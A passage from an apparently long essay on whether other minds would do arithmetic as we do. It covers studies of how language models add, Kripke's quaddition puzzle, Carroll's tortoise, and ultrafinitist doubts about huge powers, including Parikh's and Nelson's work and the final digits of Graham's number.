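| 3 and 4 | 0.8% |

Wrong answers were often close to the right ones. Those from another small model, Qwen3.5-2B, missed by an average of 1.1%. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave was still odd or even as it should have been 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for random wrong digits. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than it tracks the exact digit. This would fit the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found, since odd and even numbers sit at opposite points on a circle of 2. But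 the Llama and Gemma models that Bolton and colleagues tested showed no such pattern, and they haven't yet looked inside Qwen.

Writing out the steps often helps a model, as it does people, because it turns one hard multiplication into many easy ones. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out that the model still has to get each step right.

A calculating tool helps more. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually wrote a short program to do the addition, and its accuracy no longer fell sharply with length. It still made occasional errors because it hadn't used the tool or had miscopied the result, much as Shanks miscopied his own digits. However, a correct answer from the tool is little evidence of the network's own ability at arithmetic, since human-written software did the adding. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be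 more accurate without tools.

### Answers learned from people

A sceptic can object that this agreement is partly built in. Language models learn from text that includes many sums done by people, mostly correctly, and developers train them further on problems with known solutions. The small networks had to match a table of answers that researchers had worked out.

The similarities between models also come largely from human writing. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that models from different families represent numbers with the same main frequencies. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found repeating patterns with intervals of 2, 5 and 10 in models with very different designs. But they found the same patterns in a simple count of how often each number appeared in the training text. Presumably people write round numbers like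 50 more often than numbers like 47, and the models learn this.

A model can have these patterns without being able to use them. The patterns were even stronger in an LSTM, an older type of network, than in a modern language model, but Fu and colleagues could not recover a number's last digit from the LSTM's internal representation of it any better than by guessing.

They also trained networks on sums alone. With numbers of up to nine digits, the networks again developed intervals of 2, 5 and 10, so human prose isn't the only source of these intervals. But networks trained on sums in base 15 developed intervals of 3, 5 and 15, and those trained in base 16 developed no such regular pattern. The intervals therefore depend on the numeral system in the examples, and we shouldn't expect an alien that writes in base 15 to have our circle of 10.

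People gave the networks a goal and many of the answers, but the objection is weaker against the methods and answers the networks found themselves. Nanda and colleagues' network found the answers to the 70% of sums left out of its training, and nobody programmed it to use cosines. Claude's training data included many explanations of carrying, but Claude seems to add in another way.

The goal is still a large part of what we want to explain. If the researchers had filled their table with the results of some other simple operation, training would have pushed the network towards that operation. A schoolgirl also learns from examples and correction. If she works out that 23 × 89 is 2,047, we credit her with the answer, but we wouldn't treat it as evidence that beings without schools would multiply.

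Training also explains why the models calculate at all. Bie and colleagues' models added 100-digit numbers that nobody needed, but only because their developers had built them to respond to requests. We can't infer from this whether a reasoner with its own purposes would do the same.

A better test, which none of these studies ran, would train a network on something other than human numerals, such as moving objects, and check whether it learned exact addition without being rewarded for it. Even training on correct sums may not be enough for a network to learn ordinary addition. When Fu and colleagues trained networks on sums no higher than 999, with a single token for each number, different networks represented numbers differently. Of two networks that differed only in their random starting point, one learned to handle new sums and the other never did. The examples also fitted more than one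 rule, because addition that starts again from 0 at 1,000 gives the same answers as ordinary addition for every sum below 1,000.

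## An adder that departs from us on large numbers

A person's past sums fit more than one rule, just as the networks' training sums did. The philosopher Saul Kripke based a well-known puzzle on this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a stranger has done thousands of sums with numbers below 57 and always given the answers we would. We ask her for 68 + 57, and she says 5. When we ask her to check, she says 5 again and sincerely insists that she is adding as she always has.

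### Quaddition

She may have been following a rule that Kripke called quaddition, or "quus" for short:

```
x quus y = x + y     if x and y are both below 57
x quus y = 5         otherwise
```

| Numbers | Addition | Quaddition |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 56 and 57 | 113 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

The 57 whole numbers from 0 to 56 make 3,249 ordered pairs. The stranger could have added every pair, and all the answers would still fit both rules. A longer record wouldn't help. Whatever its largest number is, we can define a rule that matches addition up to that number and gives 5, 6 or any other number beyond it, so infinitely many rules fit any finite record.

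In Kripke's own version, you are the adder, and you have never added a number as large as 57. A sceptic tells you that you have always meant quaddition by "plus", so you should now answer 5 if you want to go on as before. Kripke called this claim "absolutely wild", but it isn't logically impossible, so if it is false, some fact about you must make it false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants that you remember everything and reason perfectly, and asks only which fact makes it true that you meant addition.

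The sceptic can use an easy sum. Tennant (1998), in *indubitability (or "certainty")*, notes that anyone can survey the whole of 57 + 68, and that many other easy problems would serve as well. But the sceptic can also choose a rule that departs from addition only at numbers as large as he likes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes a rule called skaddition, which matches addition for all numbers small enough for us to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for the rest.

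Suppose skaddition departs from addition at numbers with 10^30 digits. A computer that read a billion billion digits a second would need more than thirty thousand years to read one such number, so nobody has ever added two of them. An alien that meant skaddition would agree with us about 7^13, the record prime and every other calculation anyone has finished, and would differ from us only on sums that neither of us will ever do.

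### Past answers, instructions and images

Your past answers fit both rules, so they can't be the fact the sceptic wants. You could reply that you learned instructions rather than a list of answers, for example "count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result". The sceptic then suggests that by "count" you meant "quount". Quounting a heap might mean counting it in the usual way, unless it was made by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case the answer is 5. All your past counts fit this meaning too.

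The school method of adding in columns looks more promising. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* lists it among the possible answers. For 68 + 57, you add 8 and 7, write 5, carry 1, and then add 6, 5 and 1 to get 125. You have done each of these small sums before. But perhaps your instruction was to use columns when both numbers are below 57 and to write 5 otherwise, and no sum you have done so far would show which instruction you were following.

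The recursion equations are a better candidate still, because only addition obeys them. Since 56 quus 56 is 112, the equations require 56 quus 57 to be the next number, 113, but it is 5. If the stranger accepts the equations for all numbers, she has made a mistake by her own rules. The sceptic can't fault this proof, so he questions what you meant by "all numbers". You have applied the equations only to sums of numbers below 57, and perhaps those were all you meant. If you answer that you meant all numbers without exception, he asks what you meant by "without exception". Each explanation needs another, because he can always find a second way to read it.

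A picture in your mind has the same problem. You may imagine two heaps sliding together whenever you hear "plus", but someone who means quaddition could imagine the same thing, and the picture doesn't show what to do with 68 and 57. You may also have a special feeling when you mean addition, but that feeling, like a headache, doesn't determine that you should answer 125.

An alien's arithmetic textbook would raise the same problem. Even if the recursion equations were on the first page, we would still have to decide what the alien's sign for "all" covered. We could look at how the alien used the sign elsewhere, perhaps for stars or grains of sand. That would be good evidence by ordinary standards, but the sceptic would point out that those uses were finite too.

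### What a person would answer

Another reply, the dispositional view, is based on what people would say rather than what they have said. It holds that to mean addition is just to be disposed to give the sum. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. In the same way, you were disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57 before anyone asked you. This view can explain why you and the stranger meant different things, since she was disposed to answer 5 and you weren't.

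Kripke's first objection was that dispositions are finite too. You aren't disposed to give the sum of two numbers with 10^30 digits. If someone asked for it, you might "die of old age before the questioner completes his question" (quoted in *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument*). Your dispositions therefore fit skaddition as well as they fit addition.

The second objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Smith, who regularly fails to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say he means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he means an operation without carrying, and 28 is the right answer. A defender can reply that Smith would withdraw his answer if someone counted out the marbles in front of him. But some people never accept correction, and the sceptic will ask why a disposition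 to accept it should outrank the one that produced 28.

Kripke's third objection is that we can predict what you will answer from your dispositions, but they don't determine what you should answer. If you mean addition, you should answer 125, even if you are tired and will answer 115. Kripke thought almost all his objections came down to this point. Philosophers still dispute whether meaning involves any "should" of this kind.

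One repair is to ask what you would answer under ideal conditions, with a longer life and a larger brain. Kripke replied that nobody knows what such a brain would do. The extra brain matter might drive you mad, or lead you to follow a rule like quaddition. We could specify that you would use the extra capacity to carry out your intention to add, but that would assume what we set out to explain.

Simon Blackburn defended the repair with another example about a glass. An ordinary glass would decay long before it reached Alpha Centauri, but we can still say that it would break if something struck it there. Likewise, he argued, the right answer to a huge sum is the one you would reach by repeating the procedures you already use. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could keep its present nature on Alpha Centauri, whereas you might need a brain the size of the universe to work out the sum. With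 a brain like that you would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't mean you have the potential to be world champion.

Jared Warren offered a more careful version in 2020. It considers only the answers a person gives when nothing such as drink or exhaustion interferes with her thinking. On this version, she means addition if these answers are overwhelmingly sums and the ratio of other answers to sums shrinks towards zero as she answers more questions. Critics object that she might mean some other function and keep getting it wrong. Warren has to rule this out without first saying what she means, and it is hard to see how he could.

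We could still learn a good deal about an alien from its dispositions. We could ask it sums it had never seen, including some that would expose quaddition, and watch how it reacted when we pointed out a mistake. These tests would not settle what it meant for numbers too large for it to handle. We would also know much less about its normal conditions than about our own, and at first we could not rule out that it thought clearly only when it was starving.

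### The simplest rule

*A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* suggests dropping the requirement that you get right the sums you could never reach. It proposes that you mean addition if you are disposed to give the sum of any numbers you could in principle grasp, and addition is the simplest function that fits those answers. Skaddition also fits them, but it is less simple because its definition needs an extra clause.

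The philosopher David Lewis had made a similar suggestion in 1983. He thought that some properties are more natural than others, and that things which share a natural property really are alike. Cases of adding are all alike in a way that cases of quadding are not, because the definition of quadding contains an "or", which makes it "worse by a disjunction". Quadding is therefore a less eligible meaning than adding.

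Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Kripke and Crispin Wright object instead that you don't work out what you mean by "plus" by looking for the simplest explanation of your past answers, so simplicity can't be what you rely on when you say 125. Their objection has less force when we are trying to understand an alien, because we have to compare explanations from the outside anyway.

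Lewis's idea works well for quaddition. We can define quaddition from addition by adding one clause, but nobody could recover addition from the results of quaddition alone, because every large pair gives the answer 5. But suppose an alien's basic operation gave the ordinary sum for small numbers and one more than the sum for large ones. We and the alien could each define the other's operation as our own with an exception. To call ours simpler, we would have to appeal to something else, such as the successor, and the sceptic could ask what the alien meant by that.

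Addition isn't always the simplest description of a machine either. Many computer circuits add numbers of 32 binary digits and drop whatever doesn't fit, so that they start again from 0 at 2^32, or 4,294,967,296. Here is what a program that used only such numbers would give for powers of 7:

| Power | Ordinary value | Value with 32 binary digits |
|---|---|---|
| 7^11 | 1,977,326,743 | 1,977,326,743 |
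| 7^12 | 13,841,287,201 | 956,385,313 |
| 7^13 | 96,889,010,407 | 2,399,729,895 |

The last two results are errors if the programmer wanted ordinary powers, but correct if she wanted arithmetic that starts again from 0 at 2^32, which some programs use. The circuit is the same either way. If we found one in the wreck of an alien ship, the simplest account of its wiring would be that it does arithmetic that starts again at 2^32, but its builders might have wanted ordinary arithmetic. To tell which they wanted, we would need to know what they used it for and whether they took care to keep its results below 2^32.

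### Meaning as a basic fact

All the replies so far have been attempts to explain meaning in terms of something else. Another reply is that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact about a person, with nothing further that it consists in. Kripke admitted that this might be irrefutable in a sense, but he called it desperate. Meaning addition would be a state of a finite mind that somehow settles the right answer to infinitely many sums. You would also have to know that you were in that state without inferring it from anything.

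Some philosophers think Kripke dismissed this reply too quickly. Colin McGinn says the sceptic simply assumes that facts about meaning must reduce to facts of another kind. John McDowell objects to the step that starts the regress, in which the sceptic treats whatever is in your mind as a sign that needs interpreting. Every interpretation then needs another. If understanding "plus" doesn't require interpreting it, you don't need an interpretation that nobody could misread. McDowell's critics answer that he still has to explain how understanding guides anyone to 125.

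If meaning is basic, an alien could mean addition even for numbers it will never reach. But we could not observe this directly, so we would have to judge from its answers, definitions and corrections, which is the same evidence we had before.

### Agreement with a community

In the solution he puts forward on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke accepts that no fact about a person settles what she means. But other people are entitled to say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes aren't bizarre. If a customer asks for five red apples, and the grocer recites the numerals up to five while handing over an apple for each, they can say that they both mean five by "five". The stranger who answers 5 to 68 + 57 fails this test.

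On this view, it makes no sense to say that someone considered entirely alone is following a rule, because whatever seems right to her is right. Rovelli's fluid mind would therefore not count as following a rule, at least until somebody else compared answers with it. G. P. Baker and P. M. S. Hacker objected that a practice requires repeated action but not several people. Blackburn added that a solitary person could check her responses against her own past ones. He also pointed out that a community's dispositions are finite, so they fit skaddition as well as one person's do, and everyone on Earth could mean skaddition without anyone noticing.

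Kripke could answer that his solution describes when we may reasonably say that someone adds, and that he never promised a fact that rules out skaddition. We could apply the same standard to an alien, and a long run of matching answers and understandable errors would be enough to say that it adds. On this view, there is no further fact about whether the alien "really" meant addition for numbers too large for anyone to add.

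### The sum and the speaker

Philosophers have not agreed on any of these replies. But even if they all fail, the puzzle doesn't make the sum of 68 and 57 uncertain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that 125 is correct in two senses. It is the sum of 68 and 57, and it is the right answer to "68 + 57 = ?" provided that the speaker uses the plus sign for addition. The sceptic challenges only the second. He accepts that 125 is right if you meant addition and that 5 is right if you meant quaddition.

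He needs the first sense to state his puzzle. His definition of quaddition contains a plus sign, and the stranger's answer is odd only because the sum is 125. *Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation*, a set of lecture notes, spells out the assumption that the people discussing the paradox share an understanding of "plus" and that only the imagined speaker's meaning is in doubt. Addition and quaddition each have exactly one result for 68 and 57, and the open question is which operation the speaker performs.

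The sceptic goes on to argue that if no fact settles what you meant in the past, no fact settles what anyone means now. The sentence "68 + 57 = 125" would then have no meaning and couldn't be true. Kripke called this conclusion "insane and intolerable", and it also defeats itself, since the sceptic's own sentences would be meaningless too. Even if we accepted it and lost a way to state the sum, we would have no reason to think that the sum was 5. Showing that the sum itself is open would require a further premise, such as the view Dummett found in Wittgenstein, that each new result depends on a decision.

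An alien that answers 5 when asked for 68 + 57 is therefore either adding badly or quadding correctly, and the sum is still 125. If the alien meant skaddition, or if nothing settled whether it did, we might not agree with it about sums that nobody will ever do, but only because we weren't all talking about addition. The same doubt arises about whether any two humans both mean addition.

### Carroll's tortoise

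Suppose we are satisfied that an alien means addition, and it still says that 68 + 57 is 5. If we showed it a proof, it might accept every premise and refuse the conclusion. Lewis Carroll described such a case in a short dialogue in *Mind* in 1895. Nobody published a response to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, but it is now a classic of the philosophy of logic, according to Abeles and Moktefi's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (2017).

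Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, takes his example from Euclid, but a line from a proof about addition works just as well:

```
A   For all numbers a and b, a + S(b) = S(a + b).
B   68 and 56 are numbers.
Z   So 68 + S(56) = S(68 + 56).
```

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z, because he would first need to grant D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He grants D as well, and then asks for E. When the narrator passes by some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

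Achilles goes wrong by treating the step from A and B to Z as one more thing to believe. However many premises the Tortoise accepts, he still has to draw a conclusion from them. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch's point that learning to infer "is learning to do something". Boghossian finds a similar regress in following any rule. To add 68 and 57, you seem to need to infer what the rule for addition requires for those numbers, but inferring is itself following a rule.

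*No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, an essay posted online, uses the dialogue to argue that no proof could persuade every possible mind. Some possible minds reject modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". Others think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. If someone asks why they keep using a method that always fails, they answer that it has never worked before. The essay grants that such minds would probably not evolve or last long, but says it is easy to imagine a mind that copes well in general and can't be reasoned with on one particular question. An alien could build bridges and still give an answer to 68 + 57 that no argument would change.

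The essay denies that this threatens objective truth. Some people may believe that the Earth is a few thousand years old whatever evidence they see, but nobody takes this to show that the Earth has no definite age. Likewise, the proof that 68 + 57 = 125 doesn't assume that everyone will accept it, so a mind that rejects it hasn't shown that it is faulty.

A commenter on the essay separates two meanings of "universally compelling". In the first, an argument would convince even a rock, and no such argument exists. In the second, which is what people usually hope for, it would convince any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. Another commenter calls this a dodge if "sane" just means "accepts modus ponens". A third replies that a sane mind tends to reach true conclusions from many different bodies of evidence. We can then argue that sane minds will use modus ponens because refusing it leads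 to false beliefs, so the claim isn't true merely by definition. However, we have to use our own logic to judge which beliefs are false, so the argument would not persuade the Tortoise.

A mind can also resist proofs and still calculate correctly. A pocket calculator gives 125 for 68 + 57, although no argument could persuade it of anything. Lewis Carroll's Tortoise refuses every conclusion Achilles offers, but he keeps count of the steps in the argument.

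## Mathematicians who doubt that very large powers exist

Some human mathematicians accept that 7^13 = 96,889,010,407 but doubt that 10^10^10 stands for any number. Hamkins (2025), in *A Potentialist Conception of Ultrafinitism*, defines their position, ultrafinitism, as the view that only comparatively small or accessible numbers exist. Others call it strict finitism.

In 1955 the Dutch mathematician David van Dantzig published a paper titled "Is 10^10^10 a finite number?" The number is 10 to the power ten billion. The obvious reason for answering yes, that anyone who counted for long enough would reach it, relies on counting that nobody could ever do.

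How far a person can get also depends on the notation:

| Number | Digits in base ten | Strokes in a tally |
|---|---|---|
| 7^13 | 11 | 96,889,010,407 (about 3,070 years at one a second) |
| 2^100 | 31 | About 1.27 × 10^30 |
| 10^10^10 | 10,000,000,001 | More than the atoms in the observable universe |
| 10^10^100, a googolplex | More than the atoms in the observable universe | Far more still |

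Someone who had written a million strokes every second since the Big Bang would have finished less than a millionth of the tally for 2^100. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations in that time. If each operation had added 1 to a running total, the total would still be below 2^400.

The philosopher Michael Dummett concluded in *Wang's Paradox* (1975) that a strict finitist has a different collection of natural numbers for each notation rather than a single collection. He gave 10^10^10 as a number plainly too large for anyone to write out in ordinary digits. Its ten billion digits would now fit on a cheap memory card, so the collection also changes with technology.

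### Esenin-Volpin and the powers of 2

The best-known ultrafinitist was Alexander Esenin-Volpin, a Soviet mathematician, poet and dissident. Hamkins quotes a story by the logician Harvey Friedman, who challenged Esenin-Volpin during a lecture. Friedman asked where in the list 2^1, 2^2, 2^3 and so on the numbers stop being real if 2^100 isn't.

Esenin-Volpin asked Friedman to be more specific, so Friedman began by asking whether 2^1 was real. Esenin-Volpin said yes almost at once. He said yes to 2^2 after a noticeable pause, and to 2^3 after a longer one. A few questions later, Friedman saw that Esenin-Volpin would always say yes, but would take about 2^100 times as long to say it for 2^100 as he had for 2^1.

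If the first answer had taken one second and each delay had been double the last, the two men would have reached 2^25 after just over a year. Esenin-Volpin never had to name a number that was real but whose double was not, and he never disputed that 2^3 is 8.

His 1970 account of feasible numbers was more definite. Haniková (2026), in *Vopěnka's Alternative Set Theory as a framework for feasible numbers*, quotes his description of them as "those up to which it is possible to count". On this account, zero is feasible, and if *n* is feasible, so is the next number, but 10^12 isn't. (Counting that far at one number a second would take about 31,700 years.) He called feasibility an empirical notion, so he didn't have to accept proofs about it by induction. He also rejected the assumption that there is only one series of natural numbers, and allowed one that never reaches 10^12 as well as one that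 contains it.

### Nelson's objection to induction

Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, had a more technical doubt about induction, which he explained in *Warning Signs of a Possible Collapse of Contemporary Mathematics* (2006). He had no objection to large, useless sums. He once gave his young granddaughter two arbitrary seventeen-digit numbers to add, chosen so that she never had to carry, and she was overjoyed to hear that nobody had ever solved that problem before.

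Induction seems harmless for a number someone can write as a row of successors, because we can check the property one step at a time from 0 to that number. Mathematicians also use induction to prove that the equations for exponentiation always lead to such a row, which Nelson thought was circular. Reducing 2^*y* to a row of successors takes at least 2^*y* steps, so anyone who says that the reduction ends is already assuming that 2^*y* is a number one can count to. The assumption is safe if all the numbers exist beforehand as a completed totality, but Nelson considered that totality a fairy tale.

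The earlier theorem that a weak theory settles every closed equation depends on the same assumption, since its proof starts by reducing each expression to a row of successors. Nelson therefore asked how much arithmetic he could recover without it. He started with "counting numbers", about which he assumed only that 0 is one and that the successor of a counting number is another. He then picked out two stricter kinds:

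```
x is additionable:    y + x is a counting number for every counting number y
x is multiplicable:   y × x is additionable for every additionable number y
```

Every additionable number is a counting number, because *y* can be 0. The sum of two additionable numbers, *x* and *z*, is also additionable. For any counting number *y*, *y* + *x* is a counting number because *x* is additionable, and (*y* + *x*) + *z* is then a counting number because *z* is additionable. This equals *y* + (*x* + *z*), so *x* + *z* meets the definition. Similarly, the product of two multiplicable numbers is multiplicable, because (*y* × *x*) × *z* equals *y* × (*x* × *z*). Nelson also proved that 0 is multiplicable, and that successors and sums of multiplicable numbers are too. He could therefore add and multiply these numbers freely and always get a counting number.

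The same method fails for powers because they can't be regrouped:

```
(2^2)^3 = 4^3 = 64
2^(2^3) = 2^8 = 256
```

Nelson's theorem still covers many individual powers. Since 2 is multiplicable, 99 multiplications show that 2^100 is a counting number. Taking a tenth power ten times gets us from 10 to 10^10^10, and each tenth power takes four multiplications, so forty are enough. A googolplex takes four hundred. A tower of six 2s takes 65,536 squarings, which a computer could do symbolically. But a tower of seven 2s takes 2^65,536 squarings, a number with 19,729 digits. A proof that every power exists would have to cover all such towers at once.

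The logician Rohit Parikh had already proved a more general result, which covers more than this one failed method. As Buss explains in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, Parikh studied a theory that allows induction only for properties one can check without searching past a stated limit, and he proved that this theory cannot establish that every power exists. Roughly, one takes a number *N* beyond everything reachable from 0 (a nonstandard number) and keeps only the numbers below *N*, *N*^2, *N*^3 or some later power in that list. The product of any two kept numbers is also kept, but *N*^*N* is too large. Hamkins points out that the theory still proves that 2^100 exists. It can prove this for each ordinary power separately, but not for all powers in a single theorem.

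### A contradiction too long to reach

Esenin-Volpin's notion of feasible numbers looks inconsistent. It assumes that 0 is feasible, that adding 1 to a feasible number always gives another feasible number, and that 10^12 is not feasible. But starting from 0 and applying the second assumption 10^12 times proves that 10^12 is feasible. The natural defence is that nobody could write out such a proof.

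Parikh turned this defence into a theorem. Parikh, in *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971), began from a question about 67^257^729: what does it mean to say that this number has an ordinary numeral when nobody could ever obtain it? He then took the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for arithmetic, and added a symbol F for "feasible", with three further axioms:

- 0 is feasible.
- If *x* is feasible, so is S(*x*).
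- Some particular enormous number is not feasible.

Parikh didn't allow F in induction, because that would have immediately proved every number feasible. The theory is still inconsistent, since one can in principle reach the enormous number one step at a time. But he showed that any proof of a contradiction must be extremely long. Carbone (1999) writes in *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* that sufficiently short proofs in this theory prove only true statements of arithmetic.

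The number in Parikh's theorem has to be far larger than Esenin-Volpin's 10^12. Parikh's first two axioms are the same as Nelson's axioms for counting numbers, so Nelson's shortcut works for feasible numbers too. Four multiplications get from 10 to 10^12 (10^2, 10^3, 10^6, 10^12), so anyone who uses Peano arithmetic and ordinary logic can prove in a page or two that 10^12 is feasible. To deny this, a follower of Esenin-Volpin would have to restrict the logic as well. Parikh's theorem needs a number like a very tall tower of powers, for which even proofs that use the shortcut are too long.

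The weak theory guaranteed agreement only between consistent systems, since an inconsistent one can prove anything. Parikh's result extends that agreement, in practice, to some inconsistent systems. Aliens whose axioms contained his contradiction could do arithmetic for as long as their species lasted without ever writing a proof long enough to reach it or proving a false sum.

### Dummett's heap

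Dummett thought the idea of a feasible number was incoherent, however long the proofs. He compared it to the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so removing grains one at a time seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. "Feasible" leads to the same problem, since it would be absurd to say that people can write out the numeral for some number but not for the next.

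A strict finitist can answer that an argument with too many steps isn't a proof, because nobody can follow it. Dummett used this standard against the strict finitist. Suppose that we can follow a proof of 9,950 steps but certainly not one of 10,050. Call *n* "small" if we can follow a proof of *n* + 100 steps. Then 0 is small, and if *n* is small, *n* + 1 surely is too, because one extra step makes no difference. Repeating this 9,950 times proves that 9,950 is small, and we can follow a proof of that length. But 9,950 isn't small, because we can't follow a proof of 10,050 steps.

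Dummett used one of Esenin-Volpin's own examples, the heartbeats of a person's childhood. After each heartbeat in childhood, the person is still a child when the next one comes, so there seems to be no last one. Yet anyone can easily name a number larger than the total. Dummett concluded that no collection really has both properties and that strict finitism is "an untenable position".

Several philosophers have replied to Dummett. Magidor (2007), in *Strict Finitism Refuted?*, questions whether strict finitists have to believe in a collection of numbers that has an upper bound but contains the number after each of its members. She also argues that Dummett failed to show that this belief is inconsistent by the finitist's own standards. *On the Coherence of Strict Finitism* (2019) finds that some but not all of her counterarguments work. Dean (2018), in *Strict Finitism, Feasibility, and the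 Sorites*, uses nonstandard numbers to model vague words. In this model, if a word like "small" applies to one number, it also applies to the next, yet it doesn't apply to every number and has no sharp boundary.

Gorbow and Linnebo (2026), in *Feasible constructivism*, replace "possible in practice" with a standard idea from computer science. A method is feasible if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. School multiplication is feasible because doubling the length of both numbers roughly quadruples the work. Calculating 2^*n* is not feasible, because the answer has *n* + 1 binary digits, so each extra binary digit in *n* roughly doubles the length of the answer. This definition avoids the heap paradox because it sorts methods rather than numbers, but that also means it doesn't settle whether 10^10^10 exists.

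Dummett's argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants an exact theory of where the numbers run out. It is a weaker objection to the doubt itself, because the concept of childhood leads to the same paradox and nobody infers that there are no children. Ultrafinitists also object to ordinary logic. Hamkins notes that its rules let us speak freely of an expression with 2^100 ones in it, although nobody could ever write one. He thinks each side can fairly accuse the other of assuming its own view of the numbers from the start.

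### Nelson's claim that arithmetic is inconsistent

In September 2011 Nelson announced that he could prove the Peano axioms inconsistent. If he had been right, every equation would follow from those axioms, including false ones such as 7^13 = 5.

Nelson's argument used a theorem by Gregory Chaitin about the shortest description of a string of digits. Each consistent theory has a limit, *L*, and can never prove that any particular string needs a description longer than *L* bits. Nelson applied one value of *L* to a long series of theories. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that this works only for theories that can themselves be described in fewer than *L* bits. There are only 2^*L* − 1 descriptions that short, and Nelson's series contained more than 2^*L* theories, so at least one of them needs a longer description and the argument fails there. Daniel Tausk, a mathematician in Brazil,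 found the same error independently.

Nelson at first disputed the correction, but he accepted it and withdrew his claim within about a week of the announcement. He didn't change his mind about infinity and went on looking for a contradiction until his death in 2014.

Nelson had written in 2006 that mathematicians with widely divergent views of the foundations can agree on whether something is a proof, since "it is just a matter of checking". His acceptance of Tao's correction supports this. Nelson admitted to loathing the idea of a completed infinity and had a strong motive to reject the correction, while Tao works with infinite collections every day. But both men had learned what a proof is from the same tradition. Their agreement is good evidence that opposite beliefs about infinity needn't stop people from agreeing on whether an argument is valid, but much weaker evidence about a reasoner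 who had never learned our rules of proof.

### The last ten digits of Graham's number

*Model Theory of Ultrafinitism II* (2023) describes a theory with an axiom that Graham's number is not feasible. Ronald Graham used numbers of this size to set an upper limit in a problem about colouring the lines between the corners of many-dimensional cubes. Graham's number is a power tower of 3s so tall that nobody could write even its height in ordinary digits, but we know that its last ten digits are 2464195387.

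Much smaller towers show how this is possible:

| Tower | Value | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 03 |
| 3^3 | 27 | 27 |
| 3^3^3 | 7,625,597,484,987 | 87 |
| 3^3^3^3 | A number with about 3.6 trillion digits | 87 |

The powers of 3 end in 3, 9, 7 and 1 in turn, so the last digit depends only on the remainder when the exponent is divided by 4. From the second row on, the exponent is an odd power of 3 (3, then 27, and so on), and every odd power of 3 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The last digit is therefore the third in the cycle, 7, however tall the tower is.

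The last two digits of the powers of 3 repeat every 20 powers. From the third row on, the exponent leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 20, and 3^7 is 2,187, so these towers all end in 87. Each further 3 fixes at least one more final digit. Every tower of eleven or more 3s ends in 2464195387, and so does Graham's number. The calculation uses only remainders below ten billion, so an ultrafinitist can check every step.

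The first digit is harder to find, because it depends on the size of the whole number. For 3^27, we multiply 27 by the base-ten logarithm of 3, about 0.47712, and get 12.882. The first digit is 7, because 10^0.882 is about 7.6. For a tower of four 3s, we need the logarithm to about fourteen places, and the first digit is 1. For a tower of five, we need more than 3.6 trillion places, which a very large computing project might manage. For six, the number of places needed itself has trillions of digits. Nobody knows a shortcut, so we can't compute the first digit of Graham's number.

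Whether anyone can know the first digit of Graham's number depends partly on the base. The number is a power of 3, so in base three it is a 1 followed by zeros, and an alien that wrote in base three would know its first digit immediately. In base ten, most mathematicians would say that the first digit exists although nobody will ever know it, while an ultrafinitist would say that there is no such numeral and so no first digit. They can't disagree about the digit's value, because neither can name a digit for the other to dispute.

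### Whether the dispute is about values

No one in these arguments proposes a different value for a power. An ultrafinitist who multiplied out a hundred 2s would get the usual value of 2^100, 1,267,650,600,228,229,401,496,703,205,376. Esenin-Volpin doubted that a row of that many things could exist. Nelson objected to the general claim that every number can be raised to every power, but he had no reason to object to a finished calculation of a particular power.

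Even a belief in a largest number need not conflict with our calculations. Hamkins studies a theory in which the numbers stop at some *N* and any sum or product above *N* has no value. If *N* is 100, then 99 × 99 has no value, rather than a value other than 9,801. There would be a real conflict if counting went back to 0 after 100, but the theory doesn't allow that.

Hamkins also shows that such a reasoner can get past its own limit. It can treat a row of five digits as a number, and add or multiply such rows by the school method without using any number above 100. The resulting system runs to 99,999 and obeys the same axioms, and in it 99 × 99 is 9,801. If the reasoner repeats the method with a larger base, 316, the next system runs past three trillion, which is enough to work out 7^13. Hamkins proves that every larger system that extends the first must give the same sums and products and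 agree on which numbers are prime. He takes this to show that any stopping point is arbitrary. An ultrafinitist can reply that each round makes the rows five times as long, so the reasoner will eventually run out of room to write them.

We could test an ultrafinitist alien by asking for the remainder when 10^10^10 is divided by 13, which can be found without computing the whole number. The remainders of successive powers of 10 repeat in the cycle 10, 9, 12, 3, 4, 1. The exponent, ten billion, leaves remainder 4 when divided by 6, so the answer is the fourth number in the cycle, 3. The alien could use the same method and answer 3 while still insisting that 10^10^10 doesn't name anything.

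## Reasoners who share the axioms and differ on general claims

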